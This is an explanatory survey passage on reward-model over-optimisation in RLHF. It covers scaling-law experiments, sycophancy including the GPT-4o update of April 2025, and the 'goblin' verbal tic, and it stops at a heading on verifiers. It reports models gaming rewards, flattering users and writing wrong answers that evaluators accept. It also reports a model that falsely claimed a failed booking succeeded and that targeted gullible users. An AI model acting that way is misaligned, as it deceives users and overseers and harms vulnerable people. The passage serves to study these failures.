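Selecting the response that the reward model scores highest usually gives a good one when there are few to choose from. Among 1,000 responses, there is usually a nonsensical one that the reward model scores highest whenever it appears. A test on ordinary responses would rarely reveal this fault, since it affects only one response in 1,000.

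### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Finding out where quality starts to fall would require fresh human judgements at every stage of optimisation, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. The team then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing.

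They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a confused description of a tornado highest. That response's proxy score was almost four times as high as the sponge answer's, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for individual prompts are noisy, and the clean pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

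The team varied several parts of the set-up separately:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Larger proxy reward model | Gold scores peaked higher and declined more slowly |
| More comparisons for the proxy | Gold scores improved, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons |
| Policy of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion | The policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence |
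| KL penalty added to PPO | The proxy score was higher at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in the gold score |

A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving the two responses in every pair equal odds. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved it. Longer training did not make up for having too little information about the gold model's preferences.

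The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It left the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment also tests a prediction from Lambert's scheme, that a better reward model should allow more optimisation before quality declines, even on the same tasks. Gao and colleagues kept the prompts and the policy fixed and changed only the reward model, and quality declined more gently as the reward model improved. So in this set-up, imperfections in the reward model caused the over-optimisation.

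### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well when they measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model:

best-of-n selection: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's gold reward is set to zero. The constant α mostly determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly it later declines. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol.) Both constants depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, both change smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits every size, and only β changes.

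Best-of-n needs no measurement of d, because the KL divergence follows from the number of responses: log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values rather than ones from the paper. The formula then gives:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Responses per prompt | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
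| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Picking the best of 22,000 responses would do no better than picking the best of six.

Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold reward declines more gradually. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, again illustrative values, it peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. Whatever the constants, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

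Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit the data after trying several alternatives, and did not derive them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

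Divergence is a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Policies trained with reinforcement learning diverged far more to reach the same gold score, probably because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy score. Gao and colleagues found the methods much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

Later theory explains part of this difference. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the largest gain in reward that any method can achieve at a given divergence. For the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength β, the gain is exactly

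β × (KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π))

The leap-year example can serve as a check. With a penalty of 0.5, the pass rate rose from 50 to 88 per cent, an increase of 0.38. The two divergences are 0.33 and 0.43 nats, and half their sum is also 0.38. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) fell well short of it.

The same paper shows that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with 1/β, so a weak penalty is dangerous when the reward is wrong. The gap grows this way because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β). If the reward model overrates a response by one point, a β of 0.5 makes that response about seven times as likely as it should be relative to an accurately scored one. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about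 22,000.

Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from responses unlike the training data. If so, collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses should delay it. Their formula implies that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced points would increase the gold reward by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up. They did not test this experimentally.

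### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model weighted by exp(r/β). Rearranging this gives the reward that any policy implies:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's score. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The policy never generates new responses for a grader to score, so training cannot reinforce responses that exploit a grader's mistakes.

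Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, nevertheless found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, most 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO held up better than DPO and SLiC.

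Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates peak and then decline than they are for either equation.

DPO has no separate reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues look for the cause of over-optimisation in the comparisons. In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the starting model. One person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first two responses are equally likely, so the data do not favour a policy that gives each of them 50 per cent over one that gives each of them 0.5 per cent and the unrated response 99 per cent.

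Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave much undetermined in this way. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how much of the decline in the summarisation models it explains.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether training statistics could be used to predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how often the policy's implied reward ranked the preferred response higher had little or no correlation with the win rate. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries alone did not explain it.

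### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of the reward model's size neatly, but not the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing rule in September 2026. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

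√min(log M, K)

The reasoning treats optimisation as picking from a set of random draws. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about others, so in this simple model they cannot support a better choice than the best of 2M draws. Separately, a policy that diverges by K nats from its starting point can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies.

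If the divergence K is well below log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation would still help. Once K passes log M, the data can't guide further improvement, and more optimisation mostly risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The sensible amount of divergence therefore grows with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The rule also held when noise made about a third of the labels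 disagree with the gold model's ranking.

The experiments clearly show that returns to data diminish very fast. Multiplying the data by 500, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, increases √log M by only 40 per cent. The exact formula is less clear, since plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0 per cent) and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

This result complements the older formulas. Gao and colleagues describe the rise and fall for a given reward model, while Aouad and colleagues describe how the peak moves as the amount of data grows. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates an ideal KL-penalised policy, but did not train any policies with reinforcement learning. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

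### When a KL penalty cannot protect the true goal

A KL penalty rests on the assumption that a policy close to the starting model cannot exploit the reward model much. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether this holds depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a normal distribution.

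Suppose the probability that a reward model overrates a response by more than t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. An error above one million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ responses. If a policy produces an error that large once in every 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model, its average proxy reward rises by more than 10. Its true performance hardly changes, because only one response in 100,000 differs. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003 nats, since a rare change adds little to the divergence even when it makes an event much more likely. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

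Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that, when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies combine arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, yet have no more true value than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A stronger penalty does not rule it out, because the penalty on such a policy is close to zero at any strength. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any true value.

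The theorem shows that these bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greatest when developers cap the divergence or hold it at a target, as early RLHF did. The policy can then keep raising its proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme, without increasing the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by using two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random sequences and responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal. The larger model's scores were ambiguous for random text but not for the chat model's responses, which are closer to what a policy would write. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best one they found 1 per cent of the time would have diverged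 from the starting model by more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. A stronger search might still find sequences that the model overrates more.

If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error probably did not cause the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error there was not independent of the true value. Responses that the proxy greatly overrated tended to be bad, like the impressive-sounding nonsense in the invented example. They say they cannot rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models, which they could not examine.

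Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested this explanation by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which is similar but counts large increases in probability much more heavily. In the example above, the policy's KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can inflate. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, this kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. These results support the explanation of why KL fails under heavy tails, but they don't show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails.

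### A gold standard that is itself a model

The gold reward model in these experiments scores answers no more accurately than any other network of its size. On the riddle about holes and water, it scored an answer about potholes highest, above the correct answer, "A sponge". One could object that the experiments only show two models' scores diverging and don't measure human judgement.

The objection does not affect the causal claim. The gold model produced all the labels, so it is by definition the true goal within the experiment. The proxies were imperfect copies of that known target, and optimising against them eventually reduced performance on it. This would hold even if the target were a poor one. However, the experiment cannot show at what point in the optimisation people would start to prefer the earlier responses.

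Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the difference between the reward model and the labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people really want, such as when raters choose an answer that only looks right. The set-up also leaves out noise, because the gold model always labels in line with its own scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that human raters typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels, the gold score still rose and then fell.

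Some studies start from human comparisons instead. According to Lambert, Anthropic split its human data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues report that the policy improved according to both models, but that a gap opened between their scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They suspect the gap understates the problem, because the two models shared their pretraining and so probably shared many errors.

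Their own experiments support this. They trained reward models on human comparisons and judged the policies with a larger model trained on the same data. The larger model's scores often fell while the training objective rose. The decline was clearer when the judge was a general language model that had not seen the comparisons. A reward model also gave higher scores to the responses another reward model scored highest if the two shared a pretraining run. Evaluating with a related model therefore tends to hide over-optimisation, so the decline in Gao and colleagues' results is unlikely to be an artefact of using similar models as proxy and gold standard.

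All these measurements still rely on a model as the final judge. The decline appears with several kinds of judge and with human training data, so it would probably also appear under human judgement. The measurements do not show how many nats of optimisation are possible before human ratings would start to fall.

### What ensembles fix and leave unfixed

Scoring each response with an ensemble of reward models should reduce over-optimisation if the policy exploits mistakes peculiar to one model, but should make no difference if all the models make the same mistake. Ensembles are therefore a way to find out whether the harmful errors are specific to individual reward models or shared between them.

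Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In their main best-of-n results, the penalty was half the variance of the scores. Suppose four models give a bad response 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a good response 0.8. The bad response wins under the mean, with 1 against 0.8. It loses under the other two rules, where it gets 0 and −1 and the good response still gets 0.8.

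With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the decline with a different family of models and found that one network with three scoring layers performed about as well as three separate reward models while using fewer computing resources.

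These results suggest that many of the harmful errors are specific to a particular training run. But Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to provide labels and judge the results. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, found that ensembles helped less. They compared five-member ensembles built from one shared pretrained model with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for those with separate pretraining. The advantage of separate pretraining is what one would expect if part of the error comes from pretraining. In RLHF, declines were also least common with separately pretrained ensembles, though they still sometimes occurred.

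Some errors remained in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in a particular list format rose to about 50 per cent, although only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data had that format. When they trained a model to write better summaries, its summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error. All the reward models in each ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

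Averaging the outputs of several reward models reduces only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose half the variance of each model's error is shared and half is independent. Averaging five models reduces the total variance to 60 per cent of its original value, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 50 per cent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly proved that, as an ensemble grows, the policy optimised against it approaches the one that the true reward would produce, provided the errors average out to zero. Mistakes by the people who made the comparisons remain however large the ensemble is, because every model learns from the same labels.

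## Rewards for approval and style: flattery and verbal tics

More data and larger ensembles can help a reward model predict human judgments more accurately, but this helps only if the people judging prefer good answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, a human judge's approval of it, and its score in training. The score can differ from what people approve of, which is reward-model error. People can also approve of bad answers, and a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would then reward those answers.

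Both failures raise the reward score, so they look the same in a training log. If the reward model predicts people's preferences wrongly, people will like the trained policy's answers less than its scores suggest. If it has learned a misleading preference that people do hold, they will like the answers more, and only a separate check of quality will reveal the problem.

### Reward models that misjudge people

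In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in reward models by using a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and changing as little else as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of four open reward models.

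Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4 per cent of the time. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent of the time on lists. The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two responses in that data contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and the reward models seem to have turned such slight preferences into strong ones.

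By contrast, the reward models favoured flattering responses about as often overall as people did. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore train a flattering model even if people don't particularly like flattery.

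### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. It also validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In Lambert's example, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

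OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

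An added reward can do this without any change to the main one. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still wins by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.)

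OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said trial users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

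The warning signs came from people who had spent time talking to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good metrics, and it decided to go with the metrics.

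Trial users liked the model, which suggests that the problem was a misleading preference and not just a thumbs reward that misjudged users. The complaints after launch came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose objections a small trial measuring clicks and return visits could easily have missed. Public votes can also reward style. In the same month, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. According to Lambert, it came second with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, while the version that Meta released ranked far lower.

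Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, interprets the GPT-4o episode partly as ordinary over-optimisation. He suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up clicks and that it was easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards raises whichever is easiest to raise. This is conjecture, but it is compatible with the preference itself being misleading, since a reward model could correctly learn that users like some flattery and still overrate extreme flattery.

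OpenAI's explanation is retrospective. The company calls it an "early assessment", says the changes "may have played a part", and reports no training runs that left out one change at a time. The thumbs reward is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was itself sycophantic, and OpenAI's account implies that the thumbs reward was new in April. More evidence may emerge from a subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served on OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena demands OpenAI's records on sycophancy.

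### Wrong answers that people approve

The year before, Wen and colleagues had measured whether the answers people approved of were correct, which OpenAI's user trial could not do. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

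For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and human evaluations was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between human evaluators.

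The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. They sampled 250 questions per task and didn't tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
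| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how convincing the two sets of wrong answers were.

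The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators couldn't easily follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but had a mistake that was easy to spot.

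This is strong evidence of a misleading preference, because real people approved of the answers more often while the answers got no better. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect. Evaluators with more time might have done better, since three minutes is very little for a passage that long.

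In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with harmful habits, and only 2 per cent of them rewarded the model for encouraging the habits. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions that called them gullible or dependent. It encouraged their habits and treated the other users normally.

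The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. So a small group of users with misleading preferences can teach a model harmful behaviour that does not show up in average scores. However, the researchers simulated the users with language models and designed some users to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn from such ratings, but not how often real users give them.

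### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how optimisation can amplify a slight preference for agreement even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time, and raters choose agreement over correction 62 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then scores agreement half a point higher than correction. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, so it agrees 54 per cent of the time.

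In general, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting probability, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model that hardly ever agrees with the false belief has little to amplify. If it starts at 1 per cent in the example, it ends at only 2.7 per cent.

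Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with users. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used the models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The scores alone don't show whether the higher scores for agreement reflect human preferences or errors in the reward models.

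Earlier evidence suggests that human raters contribute to sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 human comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. In a separate test on common misconceptions, crud-workers usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive endorsement of the mistake, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time.

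Optimising against that reward model didn't always make sycophancy worse. Best-of-n selection reduced two kinds, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds that were already present when it began. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) likewise found that training against another reward model, Starling-RM, made feedback on poems only slightly more sycophantic. The effect of RLHF on flattery therefore depends on which of the starting model's likely answers earn the most reward.

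Sycophancy may also depend on who rates the answers. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who co-authored the over-optimisation experiments with gold reward models, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, because a rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. Neither tested the idea, but it would apply directly to thumbs-up clicks, which come from the user who asked the question.

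### The goblin investigation

Rewards for style can also give a model a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the text needs to communicate. Frequent use of a word is not enough to identify a tic, because some texts have good reason to repeat a word. The best-documented example is the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models.

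After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's wording for tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

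OpenAI traced most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of those mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, so this concentration doesn't show that training was responsible.

The company therefore compared reinforcement-learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher, and did so in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both invited goblin metaphors and earned high scores.

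The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word "goblin". The tic could spread in either case, because training reinforces every token of a high-scoring rollout. The goblin evidence supports a causal explanation better than what OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because it shows which outputs the reward favoured during training. It is still weaker than an experiment that repeated the training without the Nerdy reward and measured how often the model used the word.

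It's hard to classify the goblins as either reward-model error or a misleading preference. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a person might reasonably prefer an answer that has one. The habit becomes irritating only when it recurs across many answers. A grader that scores each answer separately cannot detect the repetition, even if it agrees with people about every answer.

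### How the habit spread beyond its prompt

OpenAI applied the style reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of "goblin" rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions rise from 1 in 100 responses to 10 in 100 with the instructions, they might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 without them. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in the other, unless training teaches the model to treat the two settings differently.

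In actual use, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881.4 per cent under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 3.2 per cent under the default one, according to *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026). If the habit had spread in equal proportion to ordinary conversations, mentions under the default personality should have risen sharply too. Later training may have suppressed the habit under the default personality, or the training samples may have differed from ordinary conversations.

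GPT-5.5 gives clearer evidence that the habit could persist without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. Its supervised fine-tuning data, the example responses that a model learns to imitate, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

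Developers often use a model's own outputs as fine-tuning examples, which can entrench a habit. Suppose 2 per cent of rollouts mention goblins, and a mention triples the odds that the developer selects a rollout as a good example. About 6 per cent of the examples will then mention goblins, and a model that imitates them will do so at about the same rate when its own training starts. A second round of the same selection raises the rate to nearly 16 per cent. If the developer then removes the reward, a model fine-tuned on the examples will still learn the habit by imitating them.

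OpenAI describes this loop but doesn't say how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused outputs and how much from reinforcement learning. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning the creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

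### Tics with less certain causes

The causes of most other tics are less clear. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a word to a stronger one, as in "good, indeed excellent". It suggests that RLHF is probably the decisive cause of models' overuse of this figure, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares human writing with the output of finished models, not the output of models before and after RLHF. It also cites Juzek and Ward, who studied overused words such as "delve". They found no evidence that the model's architecture, its method of choosing words or its raw training data was responsible, but left open whether RLHF was.

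*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it used two methods to train the same starting model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories. One method, RaR, raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58 and sometimes left stray non-English text in the stories. The other, which compared responses in pairs and introduced its criteria in stages, lowered the measure to 7.52. The training method clearly affected repetition, but the two methods differed in more than the reward.

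The spread of a habit during training doesn't by itself show that the reward favoured it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tracked a model's style during reinforcement learning on moral dilemmas. Half of the style changes that it could replicate were significantly associated with reward, and 82 per cent of those moved in the rewarded direction. But bullet points became more common even though their association with reward was slightly negative.

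## Verifiable rewards that accept wrong answers

Much of the appeal of RLVR is that a program that compares a final answer with a known one doesn't reward flattery or other irrelevant content. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call such rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that researchers widely share this assumption. They cite an earlier survey's argument that RLVR effectively eliminates reward gaming because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

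Every verifier checks for some feature that correct responses usually have, but a wrong response can have it too. A policy can therefore earn full reward for a wrong response even if it has no access to the verifier and so cannot change what is checked, for example by editing test files.

### What a check can miss

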